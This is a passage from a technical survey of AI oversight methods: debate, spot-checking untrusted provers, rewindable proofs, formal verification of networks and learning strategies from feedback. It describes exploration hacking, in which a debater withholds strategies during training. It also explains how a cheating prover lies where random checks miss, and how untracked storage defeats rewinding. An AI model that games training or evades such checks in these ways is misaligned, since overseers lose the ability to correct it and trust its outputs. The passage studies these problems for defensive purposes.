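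| Small errors do not change the conclusions | None yet |
| Human answers have few systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers |

The fourth assumption concerns exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Training would then converge without reaching the best strategies, and the theorem would not apply. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, one of which is to freeze the prover and train the critic further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back.

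They do not think a developer could make a strong case from the sketch yet. One problem is that turning intuitive knowledge into explicit steps may require enormous arguments, which would make training very slow even if it converged eventually. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider approach because safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

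### Experiments

In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The judge could trust every pixel, so the experiment did not test misleading statements, which cause much of the difficulty in ordinary-language debates.

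Later experiments used people and language models. According to Buhl and colleagues, the studies up to 2024 gave some evidence that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a text that only they can read. The benefit had not carried over to cases where the judge had the same or nearly the same information. Those cases are closer to the ones the theory describes, where the debaters' advantage is that they can work out more than the judge can.

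Developers already use a related method at scale. Li and colleagues mention training models in mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Mathematics suits this method because people or programs can often confirm the result, but the stability condition fails for mathematical proofs because they are fragile arguments.

Two papers from October 2026 concern the judge. One is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The finding in its title matters for the safety case, in which a model that imitates human judges decides most debates. If weaker models do not correct themselves as people do, good results with human judges are not evidence that the imitating model will judge well.

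*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses the assumption that human answers have few systematic errors. Its debaters follow one plan that fixes the evidence and conclusion of each turn, and a separate style plan that controls how they connect the facts, so the presentation of an argument can change while its evidence stays the same. The theorems all assume that the judge's final answer is correct, or correct on average, so none of them protects against a judge who can be swayed by presentation alone.

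## Spot-checking a single AI system on robust computations

A debate needs at least one honest debater, which a developer may not have. With a single untrusted prover, the verifier has to rely on its own checks. The number of checks it needs depends on how easily a few wrong answers can change the result.

### When every answer matters

Some computations take about as much work to check as to run. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that to check every t-step computation that uses an oracle, a verifier must query the oracle a number of times that grows in proportion to t, which is about as many queries as it would need to run the computation itself.

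The proof builds on the earlier argument about an oracle with one reversed answer. Suppose that reversing any one of a million oracle answers reverses the output, and that the verifier asks the oracle only 10,000 questions. If a second oracle differs from the first on one of the million, chosen at random, the verifier has at least a 99 per cent chance of missing the difference. A cheating prover can exploit this without unlimited computing power by running the honest prover's program and reversing that one answer whenever the program asks for it. The verifier then receives the messages that would prove the claim under the first oracle, and accepts.

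This cheating prover does hardly any more work than the honest one. The impossibility therefore holds even if the verifier only has to catch efficient cheaters, and more rounds of interaction do not help. But the proof depends on the oracle being a random function, and two such functions can differ at a single input.

### Robustness and random checks

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of its oracle answers are wrong. A cheating prover must therefore misstate more than that fraction to reach a false output. If ε is 5 per cent, the chance that 90 random checks all miss the wrong answers is less than 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent, whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. For the same assurance, the verifier needs 459 checks if ε is 1 per cent and 4,603 if it is 0.1 per cent.

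The checks give little assurance unless the prover commits to a complete list of oracle answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer the checked queries truthfully and still announce a false output. The verifier also needs proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. Once the answers are filled in, the computation no longer needs an oracle, so classic proof systems can verify it.

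If later questions depend on earlier answers, an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from what the oracle would say to the question actually asked. Suppose a contract review first asks a lawyer whether English law applies, and the reply determines the other 9,999 questions. A prover can lie in the first answer, answer the rest truthfully, and reach a wrong result with only 0.01 per cent of the answers wrong. One early branch can therefore make a long computation fragile.

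### Four protocols with one prover

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, gives three protocols for robust computations and one for low-degree oracles. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle answers, and D is the depth of the circuit, meaning the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The questions come in d levels, and each question may depend on the answers from earlier levels. The table omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the question length and the permitted error.

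| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of answers | any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust, questions in d levels | any prover | d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust, with a hash function | efficient provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | efficient provers | n | 1 |

The first protocol uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long text and rejects texts that are far from every acceptable one. Here the text is the list of questions and answers, which the prover holds. The verifier requests entries from the prover and checks those answers with the oracle. A doubly efficient proof then confirms that the questions are the ones the computation generates.

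That last step fails when questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover may have altered some of those answers. Several slightly different lists of answers could all pass, and the prover could switch between them. In the second protocol, the prover therefore first sends a checksum of each level, chosen so that no two lists close to the correct one share a checksum. The verifier then works backwards from the last level to the first.

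These two protocols save oracle queries more reliably than they save the verifier's time. With a billion answers, ε at 5 per cent and a depth of 100, the εℓD term in the verifier's running time is 5 billion, five times the number of answers. A computation that tolerates 5 per cent of errors also tolerates fewer, so the verifier may run the protocol with a smaller ε. Its time is lowest, at roughly 630,000 steps, when ε is about 0.0003 per cent, but it must then ask the oracle about 316,000 questions, which is not worth the time saved if the oracle is a person.

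The hash-based protocol removes the term εℓD but makes soundness depend on a hardness assumption. The prover sends one short fingerprint of the whole list, proves by Kilian's method that the list leads to the claimed output, and reveals 2/ε random entries. If ε is 5 per cent, the prover reveals 40 entries, and the chance that they all miss the errors in a false list is at most 14 per cent. Repetition lowers this chance further.

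The fourth protocol does not need robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial G whose value at i is the ith question, and to a polynomial F whose value at i is the ith answer. An honest prover's polynomials satisfy F(z) = O(G(z)) at every field element z, where O is the oracle's own polynomial. The verifier checks this equation at one random element. If even one answer is wrong, F and O(G) are different polynomials, which agree at no more points than the higher of their degrees. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the verifier misses a wrong answer with probability below 10⁻³⁰. The impossibility proof fails here because two low-degree polynomials that differ anywhere differ almost everywhere. However, someone the verifier trusts must compute the value at the random point, as with any low-degree extension of a database.

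### Rewinding the prover

A developer who runs an AI model can save a snapshot of its state, ask it a question, restore the snapshot and ask something else. The restored model has no record of the first question. Guan and colleagues call a proof that uses this power a rewindable interactive proof. Theirs works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and every intermediate value. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the result.
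2. The verifier tests a few places to check that the encoding is close to that of a valid record with the claimed output. It rewinds the prover before each question.
3. The verifier picks oracle queries at random, recovers each recorded question and answer with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the oracle.
4. It accepts if every test succeeds and every answer matches.

After a rewind, the prover's reply can depend only on the snapshot and the current question. Its possible replies therefore form a fixed text, exactly as if it had handed over the whole encoding. Questioning two provers that cannot communicate has a similar effect, but the standard conversion divides the chance of rejecting a false claim by the number of questions, while rewinding leaves that chance unchanged.

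Suppose the circuit has n input bits, m output bits and S gates, and is ε-robust on the given input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier takes about n + m + 1/ε steps and makes about 1/ε oracle queries, while the prover takes about n + m + S + 1/ε steps. An honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. With ε at 5 per cent, one run includes 36 oracle checks, and 26 runs bring a cheating prover's chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

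Before the first run, the verifier must read the whole circuit once, which takes about n + m + S steps. It cannot avoid this for a general circuit, because changing one gate can change the output. The verifier can reuse what it stored, so if it applies the same procedure to thousands of inputs, the initial reading adds little time per question. For a single question, the protocol reduces oracle queries but saves little of the verifier's own time, unless the circuit has a short description.

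The guarantee fails if a cheating prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. The snapshot has to include the model's source of randomness, and the model must not be able to save notes in a file or on another machine. A language model that only reads and writes text in one session should meet this condition fairly easily. An agent with internet access does not, because the verifier cannot undo the messages it has sent. The proof therefore depends on the security of the machine that runs the prover rather than on a cryptographic assumption.

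### The experiments

To measure the protocol's overhead, Guan and colleagues reused the judge from the first debate experiment, a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. Their circuit takes a digit as input, runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image, and outputs whether more than half of the classifier's guesses match the digit. They ran the protocol on up to 50 images at each size, with an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time it takes to evaluate the circuit directly.

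| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁴ | 75 | 3.7 microseconds | 172× | 237× |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 0.24 milliseconds | 4.0× | 65× |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39× | 59× |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12× | 59× |

The robustness stays at about 30 per cent at every size, so the verifier always needs about 76 queries. It saves time only above about seven million views, which is a large but ordinary computation, unlike the crossover sizes of the new 3-SAT algorithms. The comparison also puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because direct evaluation only looked up stored answers, at about a quarter of a nanosecond each. If each answer took a person one minute, evaluating the largest circuit directly would take about 128 years of continuous work, while the verifier's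 80 checks would take 80 minutes.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task needs it. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate a plain majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and these circuits do neither. The researchers also selected images whose smallest circuit was at least 12.5 per cent robust, and they ignored the overhead of saving and restoring snapshots, though restoring a large model before every question would take time.

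The second experiment used a computation without an oracle because no other protocol for oracle computations had an implementation to compare with. Flock is a fast proof system for large batches of BLAKE3, a standard hash function. Guan and colleagues kept its underlying proof but replaced the cryptographic fingerprints with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. At the largest size, the prover took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

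Part of that gain comes from a lower security setting. A prover that works alone can keep trying until a false proof passes, so Flock is designed to make each forgery take about 2¹²⁸ units of work. A prover under the verifier's control gets only one attempt per run, so Guan and colleagues accept a chance of about 2⁻⁴² that a false proof passes. This seems reasonable for training, since even a million attempts would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

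### Long tasks and proofs for outsiders

Rewinding convinces only the party that controls the machine. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs a short proof that the prover updates after every step without going back over earlier ones. This suits AI systems that work on long tasks and keep receiving new input. For robust computations, the verifier makes on the order of λ/ε oracle queries, where λ is a security parameter such as 128. Soundness depends on the hardness of learning with errors.

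The verifier also needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. A cheating prover that can predict the checks can answer those correctly and misstate the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that some secrecy or randomness is necessary if the public setup data are much shorter than the input and the verifier makes few queries. Their counterexample is a majority vote, which is very robust when the margin is wide.

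An updatable proof also certifies the computation's intermediate states, which may be fragile even if the final output is robust. In a vote count, for example, one wrong answer changes the running total but rarely changes the winner.

### Which oversight tasks are robust

Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues distrust conclusions that a few human mistakes could overturn, so they consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. They suggest making fragile tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

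Redundancy protects against accidental errors much better than against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 separate judgments to be right, and nine people make each of them. A cheating prover can reverse one judgment, and therefore the conclusion, by misreporting only five of the 9,000 answers. The verifier would have to check about 5,400 answers at random to catch this with 99 per cent probability. Asking one trusted person each of the 1,000 questions would take far less work.

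Spot-checking works better on votes over many separate pieces of evidence. The earlier example was an argument with five levels and 99 subclaims per step. If each step is a majority vote that 66 of its subclaims support, reversing the conclusion requires reversing 17 of its subclaims, 17 subclaims of each of those, and so on through all five levels. That is about 0.015 per cent of the 9.5 billion elementary answers. About 31,000 random checks, which is a lot of human work but a tiny share of the total, would detect this with 99 per cent probability.

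The examples that motivate this research mostly lack that structure. Chen and colleagues describe a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. In Guan and colleagues' example of the company records, a model that reports a violation can point to the incriminating page for an expert to read. But if the model reports none, it may have misjudged just one page out of hundreds, which a random check would probably miss. A developer could ask instead whether at least 95 per cent of the passages are sound, which may be good enough for a training score but not for signing the contract.

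The verifier also needs a reason to believe that a computation is robust on the given input. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated the robustness from all the oracle answers, which a real verifier would not have. For a vote on fixed questions, the verifier could require a wide margin. If the prover's list shows 66 per cent in favour when the true figure is below 50, at least 16 per cent of the list is wrong, and 27 random checks will find an error with 99 per cent probability. More complicated computations would need their own analysis.

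Even an honest prover may be rejected when the oracle is a person. The theorems let the prover query the oracle as often as it likes, but an AI system would have to predict most of the human answers. If 1 per cent of its predictions are wrong, 90 checks will find at least one mismatch about 60 per cent of the time, and the verifier will then reject a correct result. The verifier could instead make more checks and allow a few mismatches. With ε at 5 per cent, accepting up to eight mismatches in 350 checks would lead to the right decision about 99 per cent of the time for both this honest prover and a cheating one.

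All these protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how to specify the task as a procedure, which is the case for much of what developers train language models to do.

### When one wrong answer decides the outcome

Goldwasser and Kalai show that a fragile computation is still easy to verify if the oracle signs its answers. A database, for instance, could digitally sign each question together with its answer. The prover then proves that it holds a valid signature for every answer it used and that these answers lead to the claimed output. To use even one false answer, the prover would have to forge a signature. The verifier does not have to query the oracle or inspect each signature, and anyone with the oracle's public key can check the proof.

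Chiesa and colleagues independently used signed answers to build proofs that are also zero-knowledge, meaning that they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. A company could use such a proof to show that a model had followed a procedure on confidential records without disclosing the records. They also prove that, without signatures, some oracle computations have no such proof, however much work the verifier does.

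A signature establishes who gave an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The source also has to produce and sign every answer the computation uses. This is easy for a database. If the oracle is a person and the computation needs a million judgments, that person has to make every one of them, which is the work that scalable oversight is supposed to avoid. Signatures therefore solve the problem of fragile computations for documents and databases, but not for human judgment.

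## Formal verification of neural networks and AI-controlled systems

Formal verification aims to prove, before anyone relies on an AI system, that the system has some property on every input in a given range, whereas debates and spot-checks test its answers one at a time. Such a proof would also cover rare inputs, such as the 100-bit trigger pattern mentioned earlier. Verifying a neural network may require searching an enormous number of cases, and broader claims about safety are often hard to verify because nobody can write down what to prove.

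### A network small enough to check by hand

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier must prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the region, or find a counterexample. A common condition is local robustness. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph, and each colour value in it may change by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The network is robust if no combination of these changes alters the class. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the region contains up to 3³⁰⁷² (more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵) images. A single proof would cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

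Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny example with one input x, two hidden units a and b, and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a − b.

If x is 0.7, then a is 0.7, b is 0 and y is 0.7. If x is −0.7, then a is 0, b is 0.7 and y is −0.7. The output always equals the input, but a verifier isn't given this fact. Suppose it has to prove that y never exceeds x by more than 0.1 when x is between −1 and 1.

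A ReLU is active if it passes its sum on unchanged and inactive if it outputs 0. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. Two units have four possible activation patterns:

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible when | y | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 | x | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 | x | 0 |
| Active | Active | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
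| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The property holds in all four cases, so the proof is complete. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues later verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Not all of these patterns can occur. If all 300 units were in one layer and took the same five inputs, at most about 20 billion patterns would be possible, but stacking the units in several layers makes that limit far higher.

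### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to even a simple property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be hard because we can translate 3-SAT into a network.

If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes the clause "x or y or z". For "not x", we write 1 − x instead of x. A network that adds up the values of m clauses outputs m exactly when its inputs satisfy all of them.

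Inputs such as 0.5, which are not truth values, could also produce that total. To prevent this, we subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output can now reach m only if the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays below m could also solve 3-SAT quickly, so no such verifier exists unless P equals NP. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one unit for each clause and one for each variable, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

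### Branch and bound

To avoid checking the patterns one by one, practical verifiers first compute a bound on the output that holds for many patterns at once. They split the problem only if the bound is too loose.

The crudest way to get a limit is to treat each quantity separately. In the tiny network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. Since x is at least −1, y − x is at most 2. This limit is far too loose because a, b and x depend on one another.

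A linear relaxation keeps some of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, and it is at least 0 and at least z. So a is at most (x + 1)/2, while b is at least 0 and at least −x. Substituting these limits shows that y − x is at most (1 − x)/2 and also at most (1 + x)/2. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so y exceeds x by at most 0.5. This bound is tighter than 2, but not tight enough to prove a limit of 0.1.

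The verifier then splits on unit a. If a is active, x is at least 0, so b is inactive. If a is inactive, x is at most 0, so b is active. This one split fixes both units, and y equals x exactly in either case, which completes the proof.

Larger problems follow the same procedure, called branch and bound:

1. Compute the range of each unit's sum over the input region. A unit whose sum cannot change sign is already fixed.
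2. Enclose every other ReLU between straight lines and work out a limit on the output.
3. If the limit proves the property, this case is finished. Otherwise, split it in two, either by fixing one more unit or by dividing the input region.
4. Continue until every case has a proof or some input violates the property.

A small input region often fixes most of the units at the start. If 280 of 300 units are fixed, at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns remain, and each successful bound rules out many at once. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, solves the linear problems differently but also splits only when it has to. In their experiments it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

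Katz et al. used their solver, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

Verification still takes exponential time in the worst case. When the limits stay loose, the number of cases can double with every split until the verifier runs out of time. A timeout leaves the question open, so the guarantee is useful only for networks and regions where the search finishes in time.

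### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in the annual competition VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 sets of problems and ranks seven tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, by Wooding (2026), announced the seventh competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

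The time limits for all the problems in a set could add up to at most six hours. A set might therefore contain 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and scored nothing for a timeout, so guessing paid only for a tool that was right more than 15 times in 16. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters |
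|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a simulated drone | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoids aircraft collisions | 13,000 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million |

The largest number in the table overstates what verifiers can handle. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The set was also in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the regular track.

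The ViT networks are the most similar to language models because both are transformers. Transformers are hard to verify, so the designers made the ViT networks unusually shallow and narrow. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Each verification problem had a time limit of 100 seconds. The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger ViT network.

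Robustness proofs are limited by more than network size. Each proof covers small changes to one chosen image, so assurance about a million images requires a million proofs, and a new image needs another. Prompts to language models differ by far more than small numerical changes. Developers also want to know whether an answer is honest or helps someone build a weapon, and neither property can be written as an inequality on the network's outputs.

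### From the network to the system it controls

Proving something about a controller's outputs does not show that the machine it controls is safe. The competition's drone problem also includes the drone's motion. A separate function assigns a number to each state of the drone, somewhat like its energy. If that number falls at every step, the drone settles into stable flight, so the verifier has to prove that it falls throughout a region of states. The proposers approximated the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network. The proof applies to that approximation, and engineers have to check separately how well it matches a real drone.

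David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three things:

- A world model describes how the system's environment behaves and how the system's actions affect it.
- A safety specification defines which of these effects are acceptable.
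- A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee may be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an asymptotic guarantee. This definition includes guarantees whose verifiers would need too much computation to run.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible, but it need not describe the whole world. A model for a warehouse robot might need only a few facts. Suppose the robot moves at up to 2 metres a second and can always stop within half a second, travelling at most half a metre as it brakes. People walk at up to 2 metres a second in any direction, so they cover at most one metre in that time. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it cannot hit anyone while moving.

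This proof needs no analysis of the neural network that steers the robot, because a short program can override the network and apply the brakes. But if a wet floor doubles the stopping time and distance, the robot needs 3 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct about the world model, but the robot would run into people.

### Computing cost and missing specifications

The robot example suggests that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require verifying the whole network, which matters because the most capable networks are far too large for current verifiers. Engineers can instead verify a small program that filters the network's actions, or require the AI system to supply a proof with every plan, much as a Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile. In the second case, the verifier only has to check the proof, which usually takes little computation.

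This reply avoids analysing the network, but somebody still has to find a proof about the world. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and deciding whether such a system can ever reach a bad one is, in general, as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A more cautious world model is often simpler to analyse, but it also rules out more safe actions, and operators will soon switch off a filter that blocks most useful actions.

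More computing power does not help engineers verify a property they cannot specify. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that TLA+, a language for modelling systems whose parts run at the same time, cannot express some of the properties engineers care about. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, contrasts databases, which have clear mathematical definitions, with user interfaces, where correctness depends partly on taste and demand.

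Supporters can answer that a specification may be narrow, and that Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. This answer works well for robots, power grids and other systems whose main dangers engineers can list and measure. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, which does harm mostly through what people believe and do after reading its answers. The world model would have to predict those beliefs and actions, and a distribution over specifications helps only if it gives enough weight to a good one.

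### Proofs that AI systems write

For ordinary software, the main obstacle to formal verification used to be the need for expert labour. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such work much cheaper. A language model may write many faulty proofs, but a small checking program rejects them, and the model then tries again.

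Ten months later this had happened on a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote the proofs.

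EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs establish that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the results, and the project took a few weeks.

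OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It puts the total at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including buffer overflow vulnerabilities.

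In November, Google DeepMind applied similar methods to the encrypted messaging system Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The proofs show, among other things, that stealing a user's current keys does not expose earlier messages. They cover a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages rather than Signal's whole code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

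A proof checker cannot check whether the trusted parts match reality. The Anthropic proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. x86 can be much harder to verify. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), a routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple RISC-V version and 316 in the optimised x86 version. Leip's team verified a complete run of an x86 program, but only for one processor and with several assumptions about the operating system. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup.

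Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce. Keles wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

### Why this does not carry over to the networks

Proofs about software have advanced much faster than proofs about large networks because of how people make the two. A programmer who writes a loop to read a block of memory usually has a reason to think that its counter never passes the end of the block, and a proof can state that reason and build on it. Gradient training produces weights without recording any such reasons, and researchers have few comparable facts about large networks. Worst-case complexity does not explain the gap. Software is the harder case in that respect, since no procedure can decide for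 every program whether it will crash. Learned proof search can find a proof more quickly, but only if one of manageable length exists.

Software also has some ready-made specifications, such as "does not crash", which is useful for almost any library. The same methods could prove that the program running a language model never crashes, but that proof would hold for any weights, including those of a model trained to deceive its users.

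The property may also be false. When Claude found a bug in a library, it could change a few lines and verify the corrected version. If a verifier finds an image that a network misclassifies, the developers usually have to adjust many weights rather than correct a faulty line, which may invalidate earlier proofs about the network. Cryptographic results also show that no efficient test can detect some hidden properties of networks.

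Developers can verify a network's output more easily than the network itself. If a language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, developers can check the proof without trusting the model or knowing anything about it. Kleppmann would prefer such a program to one written by hand. The approach works for code and mathematics, where people can state precisely what they want, but not for the advice and research reports that make up much of what developers need to oversee.

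## Learning a strategy from feedback instead of enumerating

A user may notice signs that something has gone wrong even when nobody can write down what the system should do. The universal user of Goldreich, Juba and Sudan learns very little from such signs, because it responds to each one only by moving on to the next strategy. Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that for some natural classes of servers the overhead need only be proportional to the logarithm of the server's position in the list. For position 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the overhead would be around 1,000 instead of around 10³⁰¹. Juba and Vempala confirmed a version of the conjecture in 2011 by showing that, for simple goals, finding a strategy is the same problem as online learning.

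### Universal users as online learners

In a one-round goal, every round is a separate session. The user receives a message x, sends a reply y, and succeeds or fails. The outcome has no influence on what the next session will be. The candidate strategies are functions from messages to replies, with no memory of earlier rounds. Sensing must meet two strict conditions:

- A failed session produces a bad sign at once, unless it is the last failure.
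- For each server, some strategy in the class gets only good signs after the first round.

Suppose an online learner makes at most m mistakes on any function in the class. We can turn it into a universal user:

1. Give the learner the incoming message as its next input.
2. Send its prediction to the server as the reply.
3. After a bad sign, tell the learner that its prediction was wrong. After a good sign, tell it nothing.

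Let f be the strategy that always gets good signs from this server. A bad sign means the reply differed from f(x), because f(x) would have earned a good sign. The feedback is therefore correct for f, so the learner receives at most m bad signs. Every failure except possibly the last produces a bad sign, so the user makes at most m + 1 errors.

A good sign does not show that the reply was f(x). Suppose the server accepts both "yes" and "y", and f always sends "yes". If the learner sends "y" and takes the good sign as proof that f(x) is "y", it will rule out f, which may be the only strategy in the class that always works. The learner must therefore be conservative, meaning that it ignores positive feedback. We can make any learner conservative by restoring its earlier state after each success. The rounds it retains are then all mistakes, and since the mistake bound holds for every sequence,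 there are at most m of them.

The proof of the converse constructs a goal from the function f to be learned. In each session, the environment supplies an input x, the server only relays messages, and the user succeeds by replying f(x). The sensing function indicates whether the reply was correct, so it meets both conditions. A universal user that makes at most m errors on every such goal is therefore an online learner with mistake bound m.

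The equivalence applies to generic users, which know only the class of strategies and the signs they receive. A user that knows more about its goal may do better.

### Linear threshold strategies

By the equivalence, the halving algorithm turns any N strategies with one-bit replies into a universal user that makes at most log₂ N + 1 errors. This fits the conjecture if we count only errors, but the user has to tally the votes of up to N strategies in every round. The exponential lower bound for password-protected servers does not apply, because a one-bit reply cannot contain a long password.

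Juba and Vempala found a class of strategies for which the computation is feasible too. In a linear threshold strategy, the user receives n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and replies 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c and 0 otherwise. For example, a user might read ten sensors and tell a valve to open or stay shut. The weights w and the threshold c are integers between −(2ᵇ⁺¹ − 1) and 2ᵇ⁺¹ − 1. With n = 10 and b = 8, the ten weights and the threshold can each take 1,023 values, which gives about 10³³ strategies.

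We can picture each strategy as a point whose coordinates are its weights and threshold. Suppose the user replied 0 to the message x and should have replied 1. Then the right point satisfies w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c, and the user's point does not. The inequality cuts the space in two. The user discards the side that contains its own point and picks a new point near the middle of the remaining region. If it always picks the centre of gravity, each mistake removes at least 37 per cent of the remaining volume, and the user never has to list the strategies inside. Finding a point in a region from such cuts is called convex feasibility, which has efficient algorithms.

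Eventually the region becomes so thin that all its integer points lie in a flat slice with one fewer dimension. The user continues the search inside that slice. After at most n + 1 such reductions, only the right point remains.

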